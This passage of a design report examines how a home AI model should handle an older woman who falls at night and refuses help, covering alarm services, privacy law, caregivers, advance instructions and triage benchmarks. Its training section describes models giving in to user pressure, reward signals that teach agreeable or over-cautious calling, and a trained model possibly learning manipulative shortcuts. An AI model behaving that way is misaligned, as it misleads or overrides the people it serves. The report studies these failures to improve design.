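| Call an ambulance | She can't be woken, can't breathe or is bleeding heavily, or she lacks capacity and is probably injured | No wait | All of the above, and how to get in | Ring again, and keep trying people with keys |
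| Ask for a police welfare check | Nobody can reach her or get in | Only until key holders have had a chance to reply | Her address, the reason for concern, and any deafness or confusion | Ring the emergency number again |

If she clearly has capacity, the assistant may take only the first two steps without her agreement. Smaller help might mean turning on the lights, talking her through getting up, or promising to ring her neighbour at eight. The assistant should skip steps when necessary. If she can't be woken, for example, it should call an ambulance straight away. The order should also depend on whom each user would least like to involve.

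### What monitoring centres do

A monitoring centre answers calls from pendants and home sensors around the clock. In Britain, TEC Quality's *TEC Monitoring* sets certified centres a target of answering 97.5% of alarm calls within 60 seconds and 99% within 180 seconds, not counting calls that a machine answers. Texas Health and Human Services' *Emergency Response Services Provider Manual* (2006) requires a response within 60 seconds and tells providers to treat every alarm as an emergency. An assistant that passes the woman to a centre should keep talking to her while she waits. It should stay involved after the centre answers, as British centres must until a responder arrives.

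At two in the morning, the most likely problem is that a relative's phone is off. TSA's *An Introductory Guide to Call Handling* (2020), from the British trade body for these services, tells call handlers to leave a message and contact another agency, and never to just keep ringing the same people. Texas asks providers to find two responders for each user, and allows public services to fill the role when a user has none. The South Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *Medicaid Home and Community-Based Waiver Scope of Services for Personal Emergency Response* (2025) requires a primary number and a back-up.

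When nobody speaks after an alarm, some services send their own staff. Camden Council's *Monitoring & Response*, a London procedure, has the motto "If in doubt go out", and if one of two officers thinks a visit is needed, the other must support that decision. At the home, staff ring the bell, shout through the letter box and telephone. If that fails, they look in the garden and through the windows, try a key, and ask the neighbours what they know. They request a forced entry only after trying these steps. A key safe by the woman's front door would make the police much less likely to have to break it down.

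In Texas, applicants for an alarm must sign a release that allows a responder to enter by force if necessary. If they won't sign, the case manager withdraws the referral. Users therefore agree to forced entry in advance, but the choice isn't very free for someone who can't afford another alarm.

#### When the user says no

In a short introductory guide for use alongside each centre's own policies, TSA tells handlers to overrule a user's wishes when there is serious cause for concern about the user's health and wellbeing. The guide doesn't mention capacity. A handler who followed it literally would send help to a user who had capacity, understood the danger and declined help, which fits poorly with the Mental Capacity Act.

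*Medical PERS/mPERS Basic Services*, the standard procedure of the American company AvantGuard Monitoring Centers, has the operator speak to the user through the device, then call the home, and then call a designated contact. The operator sends an ambulance if the user or the contact asks for one, or if neither can be reached. The procedure does not cover a user who answers, sounds hurt and refuses help.

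Two other parts of the procedure could cause trouble. If a user asks only for non-emergency help and the operator can't reach anyone to provide it, the user gets an ambulance. A woman who only wants help getting up therefore has a reason to say she is fine. The operator also follows the contact's instructions, which gives a lot of power to whichever relative answers the phone.

Northumberland County Council's *Community Services Business Unit 'no reply' procedure*, written for care staff visiting people at home, puts refused access in the same category as no answer, whether the person or somebody else refuses. That makes sense when somebody else refuses, but a refusal from the person herself shows that she is conscious and can speak, and an assistant should take that into account.

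#### Something between a neighbour and an ambulance

According to NHS England's *Technology enabled care referral guidance*, the ten largest providers handle over 93% of their alarm calls without the emergency services. Those calls include low-battery alerts and questions about carers' visits, so the figure doesn't show how often a person who has fallen needs an ambulance.

An audit in north-west England, cited by NHS England, looked at 3,000 calls that alarm services passed to the ambulance service over six months. Crews took 32% of the patients to an emergency department and treated 45% without taking them there. The ambulance service referred the remaining 23% elsewhere or closed the call. Many of these people needed some help, but perhaps not from an ambulance.

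English health services are therefore trying to send more of these calls to urgent community response teams, which treat people at home. In Dudley, the alarm service and one of these teams worked together, which led to 85% fewer ambulance call-outs for people injured in falls in little more than a month. But the teams' standard hours are 8am to 8pm, so the woman in the kitchen might have to wait six hours for one. Warrington's combined service runs day and night and usually arrives within an hour. An assistant has to know which services are open before it offers them.

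### Hefei's three tiers

The local government of Luyang District in Hefei, a city in eastern China, pays for the alarm system. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that over 600 older people living alone, most aged 80 or above, have devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors. Each alert sets off a three-tier response from family members, community workers and community officials.

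The system produces around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every 50 days. That is few enough for staff to follow up each one, so somebody is responsible even when a resident has no family nearby. But one type of alert comes only after a door has not moved for more than 24 hours. If a woman last used her door at 6 p.m. and fell at 2 a.m., that sensor would not raise an alert until at least 6 p.m. that day, 16 hours after the fall.

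Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't report how many alerts were real emergencies or whether residents can leave out a tier. Someone might welcome a community worker but not want an official to know she is struggling at home.

### Trusted contacts in voice assistants and chatbots

Amazon's emergency service for Alexa allows up to 25 emergency contacts. They receive one message when the user calls an agent and another when the call ends, according to Amazon's *Add or Remove Emergency Contacts in Alexa Emergency Assist*. If the user disconnects and the agent can't reach her, the agent may call one primary contact and ask that person to send emergency services for her.

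The messages disclose fairly little. According to Amazon's *Emergency Contacts FAQs*, they give the user's name and the device, plus her last known location if she called from the phone app with location sharing on. The agents and emergency crews can receive more, including any medical conditions and gate codes she has stored. Because the contacts are a single group, a son she lists in case she is unconscious will be notified even when she only wants an agent's advice. BGR's *Your Alexa Speaker May Already Have An Emergency Assist Feature* gives the service's price as $5.99 a month, which may put off some of the people who already find alarms too expensive.

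ChatGPT has had a more selective feature since May 2026, though only for self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach the contact first. Trained reviewers then review the situation and decide whether to send the contact a message. The message gives the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

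A home assistant could copy several of these choices, especially asking the contact beforehand and warning the user before sending anything. It could not copy the timing, because OpenAI aims to finish the human review in under an hour, and by then a person who has fallen can already have had a long lie on the floor.

The feature also depends on people finding it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account in September and saw no mention of Trusted Contact. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. A psychologist told NPR that people considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. Older people who hide falls from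 their children may be reluctant too, so an assistant should bring up naming a contact during set-up and suggest people outside the family.

### When the law allows disclosure against a refusal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal ground for sharing personal information. One ground, in Article 6(1)(d), is that sharing is necessary to protect somebody's "vital interests", essentially their life. Information about health needs a second ground as well. The one for vital interests, in Article 9(2)(c), applies only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Britain kept the same wording when it left the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets it out in *What are the conditions for processing?*

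ICO's *Vital interests* says a company can't use this ground for health data if the person is capable of consenting, even if she refuses. So the assistant's maker can't rely on the woman's vital interests to tell anyone that she has hit her head if she has capacity, but it can if she is too confused to consent and her life may be in danger. Even then, the sharing has to be necessary. An ambulance crew needs to know that she hit her head, but it is harder to argue that a son 200 miles away does.

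Because capacity is specific to each decision, a woman who has fallen may lack the capacity to refuse an ambulance but still have the capacity to decide that her son shouldn't be told. The assistant could then call the ambulance without her consent and not tell her son about the fall.

Britain has recently added a legal ground for using personal data called "recognised legitimate interest". ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026) lists emergencies and safeguarding among its approved purposes, and ICO's *Safeguarding condition* includes people with serious health conditions or care needs among those who can be protected. This ground alone does not let a company share health information after a user refuses help, because it only meets the requirement for a ground under Article 6, and the company also needs one under Article 9.

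Companies can also rely on explicit consent the user gave earlier. Under the GDPR she can withdraw that consent at any time, and "don't call anyone" sounds very much like withdrawing it. Her earlier consent probably no longer covers the call if she has capacity, though it is still good evidence of what she wanted if she doesn't.

American law depends much more on who holds the information. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a doctor or hospital talk to relatives involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees or does not object. If the patient is incapacitated, the doctor or hospital may share what seems to be in her best interests. When a capable patient objects, the exceptions are narrower. One allows disclosure to a person who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety.

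HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them, but usually not to a company that sells a watch, speaker or chatbot directly to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have stricter rules, such as Washington, which generally requires consent before a company shares consumer health data. Elsewhere, a device maker may be freer than a nurse to tell the woman's son that she fell, and her best protection may be the settings the maker gives her.

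Alarm providers may also have to report to whoever pays for the service. In Texas, if the provider sends a responder to the user's home, it must notify her case manager by the next working day. South Carolina requires a report within two working days of every contact with the user. A woman who fears that officials will decide she can't live alone should know about these reports before she accepts the alarm.

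### Caregivers have interests too

The relatives and neighbours on a call list lose sleep, worry, and sometimes disagree with the person they look after. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked how far a home agent should go, showing storyboards to 16 older Americans who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most participants had low incomes. In one storyboard, an agent locks the front door when a man with memory loss tries to leave, then messages his wife.

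The healthy group wanted to be in charge of the agent. One 71-year-old man thought it should do only what its user told it to. People with memory problems were more willing to let it act for them, and many wanted it to tell them and their caregivers if they were getting worse. Some also hoped it would speak up for them once they no longer could, which surprised the researchers. A 70-year-old woman suggested naming it in her legal papers, along with her end-of-life wishes.

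Caregivers generally wanted to make the final decision because they felt responsible for what happened. They also feared constant alerts. One wife said that alerts about her husband's driving would stress her, but she also didn't want him to hurt anyone.

These differences suggest that an agent should do more as its user declines, as Chang and colleagues propose. Someone then has to decide when the decline is serious enough, and the study gives a reason not to rely on labels for that decision. Seven of the 16 people in the healthy group reported memory problems on the questionnaire. They may have seen these as ordinary ageing, but an agent that treated a "yes" on a form as permission to take charge would have misjudged what they wanted.

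The study identifies possible conflicts better than it measures how common they are. The storyboards were mostly about topics like money, driving and cooking, and participants were imagining an agent they had never lived with. The people with memory problems gave their views with the relative who cared for them present, which may have made it harder to object to that relative having control.

#### Disagreement

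In *Welzijn.AI*, van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025) consulted Dutch specialists and patient representatives about a chatbot that monitors older people's wellbeing. Some were unsure whether a warning should go to a doctor, a professional carer or a relative. In a separate session, two people representing family caregivers differed on how important it was to ask the user for consent again from time to time.

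If the user has capacity, her choice of contact should prevail, even over the wishes of a daughter who pays for the device. The daughter can still decide what she is willing to do. For example, she might agree to take calls until midnight and ask for someone else to cover the night. The assistant should get her agreement in advance, because a contact who has never agreed to the job may not answer in an emergency.

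In England, next of kin have no automatic power to decide for a user who lacks capacity. Someone she appointed under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare may have that power. The assistant should know who that person is, and shouldn't assume it is whoever set up the account.

#### Overload

A 72-year-old in Chang and colleagues' study had worn a pendant in bed, and his family rang him whenever he pressed it by mistake. One such call is a nuisance, but if a detector raised false alarms every day, its calls to a user's daughter would become useless as warnings. The assistant should first settle what it can with the user, then ring the daughter only if it needs her to do something, and tell her what that is. For example, it could say "Your mother has fallen and wants help getting up" rather than "unusual activity detected", which would worry her without telling her what to do.

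#### Abuse

The contact may be the person the user needs protecting from. A controlling partner could use notifications to learn where she is or whom she has asked for help. The assistant should therefore let her change her contacts privately and should not notify anyone she removes. Visiting staff may notice things that a microphone can't pick up. TEC Quality's *TEC Response Services* requires British responders to record safeguarding concerns and refer them on.

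An assistant that calls a neighbour could say who it is and that the user needs someone at the door, and leave out the rest. Age UK Camden's *Emergency guidelines for befriending* (2026) tells volunteers who can't reach an older person to try relatives and then perhaps a neighbour, without revealing who they are unless they have to. They may say they are a friend of the family. An assistant shouldn't copy this cover story, because a neighbour who later discovers it may not trust the next call.

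### Instructions given in advance

An advance instruction is a rule the user sets while she is well about what the assistant should do if she later refuses help. It can settle questions that are very hard to settle during an emergency, such as whether she would rather see a neighbour or a paramedic.

The best time to ask the user whom to call is on an ordinary day. Many healthy participants in Chang and colleagues' study resisted help meant for a decline they didn't expect, and some feared that accepting it would make the decline more likely. So the assistant might start with a practical question, such as who has a spare key. It should then explain what each choice would lead to, including possible costs and who would hear about a fall, and read the user's instruction back in the user's own words.

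One man with memory problems in the same study imagined two meetings, one for the family to agree on what they wanted and another to explain it to the agent. That could prevent arguments later. But the user should also have a chance to give her instructions alone, because some of them may be about her family. The people she names then need to agree to be called, and a practice call would show whether the arrangement works. She should review it once or twice a year, and after any fall.

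#### A sample for the kitchen

The woman in the kitchen might have recorded this:

> If I fall and say not to call anyone, ask me what happened and tell me about the risk to my head. If I make sense, do as I say, but ask again in ten minutes if I'm still on the floor. If I don't make sense, or I stop answering, ring Joan next door, who has a key. Tell her I've fallen and nothing else. If she doesn't answer within a minute, ring the alarm centre. Call an ambulance straight away if I can't breathe, I'm bleeding badly or you can't wake me. Don't tell my son. I'll tell him myself in the morning if I can. If I ever ask for help, get it, whatever I've said here.

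The assistant still needs the questions about capacity to decide whether she makes sense. Once it has decided, the instruction covers what to do next. In the decision rule, the instruction makes ringing Joan less wrong and ringing the son more wrong.

Existing products could not easily follow this instruction. With Amazon's service, she would have to leave her son off the contact list altogether. Joan might also tell him, so the woman should talk to Joan beforehand. She should also add to the instruction what should happen if she is in hospital by morning and can't tell her son herself.

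#### Changing her mind

On an ordinary day, she should be able to change or cancel the instruction as easily as she made it. A change during an emergency is harder to handle, for example if she says from the floor, "Forget what I said about Joan."

If she has capacity, the new decision replaces the old one. Under English law, a person may likewise withdraw an advance decision refusing treatment at any time while they have capacity. If she is confused about where she is, the earlier instruction is a better guide to what she wants. The assistant should still take her distress into account, and could ring the alarm centre first if the mention of Joan frightens her.

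A user might want her advance instruction to hold even against a clear-headed refusal, and tell the assistant, "I always say I'm fine. Ignore me." Taken literally, this would let the assistant override a decision she is capable of making because of an older one. The assistant should instead take it to mean that her "I'm fine" is weak evidence, and ask more questions before believing her. This keeps most of the benefit. If she then shows that she understands the risk and still says no, the assistant should respect her present decision.

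#### May an earlier self bind a later one?

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in cases of dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient known as Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease but seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed reading, although she seemed to turn the pages at random, and she painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if such a woman had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness.

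He argued that they should follow it. People have experiential interests, in pleasure and freedom from pain, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think is good. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier self was the last one able to do that, so respecting her autonomy means respecting what that self decided.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this could sacrifice a contented person to the fears of someone who had not known what dementia would be like. People who write such documents often have little information and no chance to revise their decision after living with the illness. Many also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. Dresser thought Margo's present interests should normally come first. Agnieszka Jaworska later questioned a premise of Dworkin's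 argument, pointing out that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even when they can't plan how to achieve them.

The kitchen instruction usually reverses Margo's case, because the earlier self asked for help and the later one refuses it. Dworkin's respect for past decisions and Dresser's concern for present welfare will therefore often both favour ringing Joan. The two principles conflict if the woman once said "never call an ambulance", and now has dementia and is crying for help on the floor. Dresser's argument is stronger here, because the earlier woman may not have imagined this pain, and a crew can still consider her written wishes about treatment when it arrives. The last sentence of the sample instruction avoids the conflict by giving priority to any later request for help.

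A concussion is also unlike dementia because it may pass by morning, which makes it closer to a crisis in bipolar disorder. Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives while they are well. These describe the signs of an approaching episode and authorise treatment or admission to hospital even if the person refuses at the time. Dutch law has recognised such directives since 2008. Gergel and colleagues analysed the views of 565 British people with bipolar disorder in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021) and found that about four in five endorsed the idea. Most supporters explained that illness distorted their thinking.

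These patients usually know from experience what an episode is like and which of their refusals they later regretted. The woman may never have had a concussion or spent a night on the floor, so she relies more on imagination when she gives her instruction. But she is authorising much less than detention in hospital. Once she has recovered, the assistant can ask whether it did what she wanted. If she thinks it shouldn't have woken Joan, she can change the instruction before she next falls.

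## Training a system to make these judgments

An assistant that follows the woman's advance instruction still has to recognise when it applies. The assistant needs to notice signs of danger, ask good questions, weigh the answers and choose what to do next. Designers can write some of this as fixed rules. The model has to learn the rest from examples, and the usual ways of scoring those examples often reward the wrong behaviour.

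### Which parts to write and which to train

| Skill | Better as a written rule | Better learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing danger | Trouble breathing or heavy bleeding always leads to an immediate offer to call | Recognising "I can't seem to catch my breath" as trouble breathing |
| Questioning | Topics the assistant must cover before it closes a case | Wording, order and follow-up questions |
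| Weighing the answer | A diagnosis or a rude reply never counts as incapacity | Judging whether her answers fit together and fit the facts |
| Choosing a step | Her instruction, the order of contacts and the time limits | Spotting a situation that no rule covers |

Rules belong in ordinary code where possible, because a model may apply a written instruction in ways its designers didn't expect, as the thermal monitor did with one sentence in its prompt. But the code can fail too. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The Kenyan chatbot correctly raised a concern about a new mother's high blood pressure, but the software around it ended the session when she replied politely. Its criteria for triggering the emergency response also left out pregnancy. Rewording the model's instructions fixed neither fault, so the team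 had to change the code.

A home assistant could easily have the first of these faults. If the system closes the case at "okay, thanks" while the woman is still on the floor, training the model better won't help her.

### How health chatbots handle emergencies now

Designers would probably start with a general language model, whose main weakness is unlikely to be a lack of medical knowledge. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's, reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks that OpenAI built. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's version for clinicians, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. But knowing medicine is different from triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care.

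The most widely reported triage test is Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The team wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative's opinion. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases patients could have managed at home.

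The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies. It did worst when the danger lay in how the illness was developing, as it also does with a slow bleed inside the skull.

The format of the test also affects the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose too low a level in 17% of responses in the original multiple-choice format and 50% when they answered in their own words. However, every one of those lower-rated free-text answers told the patient to get care the same day, which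 the scorers counted as too slow. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek emergency care depended on something the patient had to check or report. That is reasonable advice for an alert adult, but a woman with concussion may be unable to check whether she is becoming confused, so her assistant would have to check for her.

More recent models recognise most emergencies when they can read a whole conversation. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 453 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier collection of health conversations. Physicians had labelled each one as an emergency, not an emergency, or conditional, meaning the answer depended on missing information.

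| Model | Emergencies recognised | Conditional cases recognised | Conditional cases sent straight to emergency care | Non-emergencies sent straight to emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 76.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.1% | 61.7% | 35.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.4% | 70.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 95.7% | 85.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 78.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% |

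The kitchen case is conditional when it starts, and these models did worse on conditional cases than on emergencies. They did worse still when they had to decide whether to ask for more information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models a patient's story in stages. When the right step was to ask a question, the models asked one only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical. Otherwise, they mostly recommended an ordinary medical appointment. The balance of errors also varied between models. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly sent 16.5% of the others to urgent care, while Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and wrongly sent 6.0%.

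You et al. ran their five models on part of the same collection. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to ask a question at 10 of the 37 points where it should have, and none of the other models did so at more than four. But when the team separately asked Jev whether it had enough information to recommend anything, it correctly answered no at 36 of the 37. It also answered no at 54 of the 98 points where it did have enough. That error is tolerable in a home assistant, since a needless question causes far less trouble than a needless ambulance. So designers should have the model decide whether it has enough information before it considers what to do.

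Developers shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that underrated an emergency. Error rates also vary considerably between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11.

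All these models are at least a few months old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The tests also mostly assume a patient who wants advice and answers questions, but Hua and colleagues point out that real users may refuse care or answer indirectly.

### When the user pushes back

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a mild form of pressure by having a friend or relative play down the symptoms in some versions of a case. Where doctors could reasonably disagree about the urgency, this increased departures from the usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses. Only about half of all the departures were towards less urgent care, so the remarks seem to have made the advice less stable as well as less urgent. An assistant that hears a husband call out "She's fine" could be affected in the same way.

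Mittal's team had simulated patients play down their own symptoms. A language model played each patient for up to ten turns, with a personality and circumstances based on the Kenyan chatbot's real users. In one conversation, the patient was 32 weeks pregnant and reported that her baby was moving less. The chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. Although this was little reason to change that assessment, the chatbot then told her this could be normal.

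At first the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the team revised its instructions and code, it did so in all nine. In one later conversation it kept to its advice through six objections in a row, including that the bleeding had stopped, that the user didn't want to waste the hospital's time, and that her partner was at work. The improvement is probably real but hard to measure, because a fault in the early rounds let details from one simulated user leak into the next conversation.

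*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) applied the same pressure to 20 models in 600 scripted conversations. The user states an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and to something read online, and finally demands agreement. On average, the models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of first answers and 75.7% of fifth answers. Telling them not to give in to pressure lowered their average rate of agreement over all five turns from 58% to 44%. Many of the models were small or old, and GPT-5.4-Mini did best, at 22%, so the averages probably exaggerate how easily a leading model would give in. The models did worst in the 200 conversations about symptoms and resistance to care.

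In all 200 of those conversations the patient needs care, and the right answer is to keep saying so. Mittal and colleagues score their emergencies in much the same way. Neither test varies whether the user is able to decide. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) doesn't address this either, because its simulated patients press for scans, antibiotics and opioids they don't need. A model trained to pass these tests could learn to treat every refusal as something to overcome.

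The woman in the kitchen might say "It's only a bump" or "I'd rather stay here." "It's only a bump" is a claim about the danger, and the assistant should keep its warning the same unless she adds a new fact, such as that she landed on her hip. "I'd rather stay here" is a decision, and the assistant should accept it if she has capacity, even though it still estimates that she may be hurt. In the decision rule, her objections should not change e unless they contain new information, but a well-reasoned answer can raise c. A good test would therefore score separately whether the warning stayed accurate and whether the assistant respected a choice made with capacity.

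### Why the usual training signals mislead

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates many responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the model learns depends on where the scores come from.

Suppose the scores come from the user's approval. When the woman says "I'm fine, don't call anyone," one version of the assistant says "All right, sleep well," and another asks what happened and whether she hit her head. At two in the morning she will probably prefer the first, whether she is clear-headed or badly concussed, so her approval can't teach the model to tell those two states apart. Mittal and colleagues make the same point about patients who have just played down a symptom, and cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. Asking her the next afternoon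 would be fairer, but the women whom the assistant failed most badly may be dead or too ill to answer.

A company's fear of lawsuits has the opposite effect, pushing the assistant toward calling for help. A family may sue if the assistant accepts a refusal and the woman dies, but few people will sue over a wasted ambulance trip or a night of embarrassment. If the company scores responses by what they might cost it, it in effect sets both F, the harm of a needless call, and A, the wrong of overriding a capable refusal, to zero. The right-hand side of the decision rule is then zero, so the assistant calls whenever there is any chance of an emergency and any doubt about her capacity. Its safety record could look excellent until people tire of the needless calls and start unplugging it.

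Designers would rarely find out what happens to her after she refuses, although that sounds like a better guide. Suppose 1,000 women each have 1.6 detected falls a year and always refuse help, and that early help would have prevented serious harm after one fall in 100. That gives 16 such cases a year among 1,600 refusals. A slow bleed might put a woman in hospital days later, and nobody would tell the assistant. If the assistant calls for help despite a refusal, the crew may report what they found, so its records will contain much more about the people it overrode than about those whose refusals it accepted. Even then, the crew can't tell it how she would have fared without help.

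Outcomes also can't show whether the assistant's decision was right. Training it only on whether people were injured would penalise it for respecting a refusal by someone who was capable of making that choice but was later injured.

### Labels from clinicians, older people and carers

People can instead judge the decision itself, using only what the assistant knew at the time. OpenAI already does something like this for health advice. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their comments become rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring further answers. In one comparison, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than other physicians did.

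Physicians are the right people to ask how likely a bleed is, but they have no special knowledge of how much it would hurt a woman if her son heard about the fall. A panel for this task should therefore include older people who live alone, some with memory problems, as well as relatives, paid carers, ambulance staff and doctors.

Each member would hear the recording and see the sensor readings, because a specialist's summary would already have done much of the interpretation that the assistant must do itself, as it did in Aydogan and colleagues' study. The members would then answer separate questions about how likely a serious injury is, whether she understands the danger, what the assistant should do next, and how bad it would be if it called an ambulance and she turned out to be fine. They should answer alone before they discuss the case, so that the doctors' opinions don't determine everyone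 else's answers.

Clinicians will often disagree about these judgments, and researchers usually remove the disagreement. You et al. left out 29 HealthBench conversations because the physicians had no single majority view. In Mittal's study, one clinician set the correct answers for Kenya and another for South Africa, and in Kenya the evaluators and the clinical lead still disagreed about how serious one error was. When Fraile Navarro's team had a physician re-examine 15 difficult responses, the level of care the physician thought appropriate fell within the test's official answer in only six.

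Suppose that of 20 panel members, 11 would accept the woman's refusal, six would ring her neighbour and three would call an ambulance. A majority label records only "accept". If designers keep the whole split, they can train the model to predict 55%, 30% and 15%. The Brier score is one way to score these predictions. It adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and a member's choice (1 for the chosen response, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Averaged over this panel, a model that gives "accept" 100% scores 0.90, and one that predicts the true split scores 0.585. Training on this score therefore rewards the model for predicting disagreement, and the assistant can treat a wide split as a reason to ask another question.

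The right response to a disagreement also depends on its cause. If members differ because some misheard her, designers should fix the recording. If they differ about the chance of a bleed, medical evidence may settle it. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how bad it is to wake the neighbour, there may be no single right answer to train towards, and the assistant should ask each user beforehand what they would want.

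### Simulated users with hidden impairments

A panel can label a few thousand recorded cases, but a model can't learn how to question people from recordings, because the people in them can't answer new questions. A simulator can provide those answers. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used one to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct a first psychiatric interview.

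The researchers began by generating 48,243 simulated patients, each with a diagnosis, a history, a personality and facts they would reveal only if the interviewer earned their trust or asked the right question. A second language model played the patient. Before each reply, it updated two hidden variables: the patient's mood and how reliably they were speaking (for example, whether they were being truthful, forgetting things or playing things down). A third model scored the whole interview, with large penalties for unsafe decisions, and training made the system more likely to conduct interviews that scored well.

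The team compared the trained model with the original in 60 pairs of interviews with psychiatrists who acted as patients. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained one in 46 pairs. The team also wrote 256 difficult simulated cases in which patients hid a crisis, invented symptoms or refused recommended care. The original model recommended too little urgency in 30.5% of these cases and the trained one in 12.9%. Many of the remaining failures came from questions the model never asked. A filter that checks a model's answers can't catch missing questions, so Schmidgall and colleagues recommend a checklist that must be complete before the conversation ends.

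To adapt the method to the kitchen, designers would give each simulated woman a hidden injury or none, and a hidden state of mind that either does or doesn't leave her with capacity. Every one of them would open with "I'm fine, don't call anyone." Some would be deaf or curt but capable, and others would be charming and have no idea where they were. Because the designers know the hidden facts, they can score the final decision exactly. With the invented costs from the decision rule and w = 0, the scores would be:

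| Hidden state | Accept the refusal | Call an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Injured, lacks capacity | −100 | 0 |
| Injured, has capacity | 0 | −5 |
| Unhurt, lacks capacity | 0 | −2 |
| Unhurt, has capacity | 0 | −7 |

The mix of simulated women matters as much as the scores. If half are injured and, independently, half lack capacity, the average penalty is 25 for always accepting a refusal and 3.5 for always calling, so a model that was unsure would learn to call. If 10% are injured and 80% have capacity, as in the earlier example, the average penalty is 2 for accepting and 5.8 for calling. Designers can include extra emergencies to give the model enough of them to train on, but they must then give each one less weight in training.

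Each question should also slightly reduce the model's reward. With the psychiatrists, Schmidgall's trained model took a median of 60 turns and the original took 8. Sixty turns might suit a psychiatric interview, but that is too many for someone on a kitchen floor. The model should also get no reward for getting the woman to say yes. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model trained to overcome a patient's guardedness could discover manipulative shortcuts, and an assistant with the same incentive might frighten her into accepting an ambulance.

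Simulated patients are more useful for training a system than for measuring how much it has improved. The gain from training looked about three times as large with simulated patients and an automatic scorer as it did when psychiatrists played the patients and did the scoring (standardised effects of 2.11 and 0.71). The simulation also gave almost no indication of which cases had improved most. Language models tend to play cooperative patients unless told otherwise, and their portrayal of a confused woman may come from textbooks. Mittal's team had local staff compare the simulated conversations with real ones and correct them over several rounds. Ambulance crews and people who have lived through delirium could do the same for simulations of the kitchen case.

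### Written principles

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the principles it trains its model Claude to follow. In it, Anthropic asks Claude always to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and generally to lean towards autonomy when a person wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves. To train on principles like these, a developer can have a model draft answers to many cases, criticise each draft against the principles and rewrite it, then learn from the rewritten versions.

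For a chatbot that can only advise, the two principles fit together well. It can tell the woman that a head injury may be serious, give her the number and leave the choice to her. Once the assistant can place the call itself, they may conflict, because "point her to emergency services" doesn't settle whether to ring them after she has said no. A home assistant needs something more specific, perhaps along these lines:

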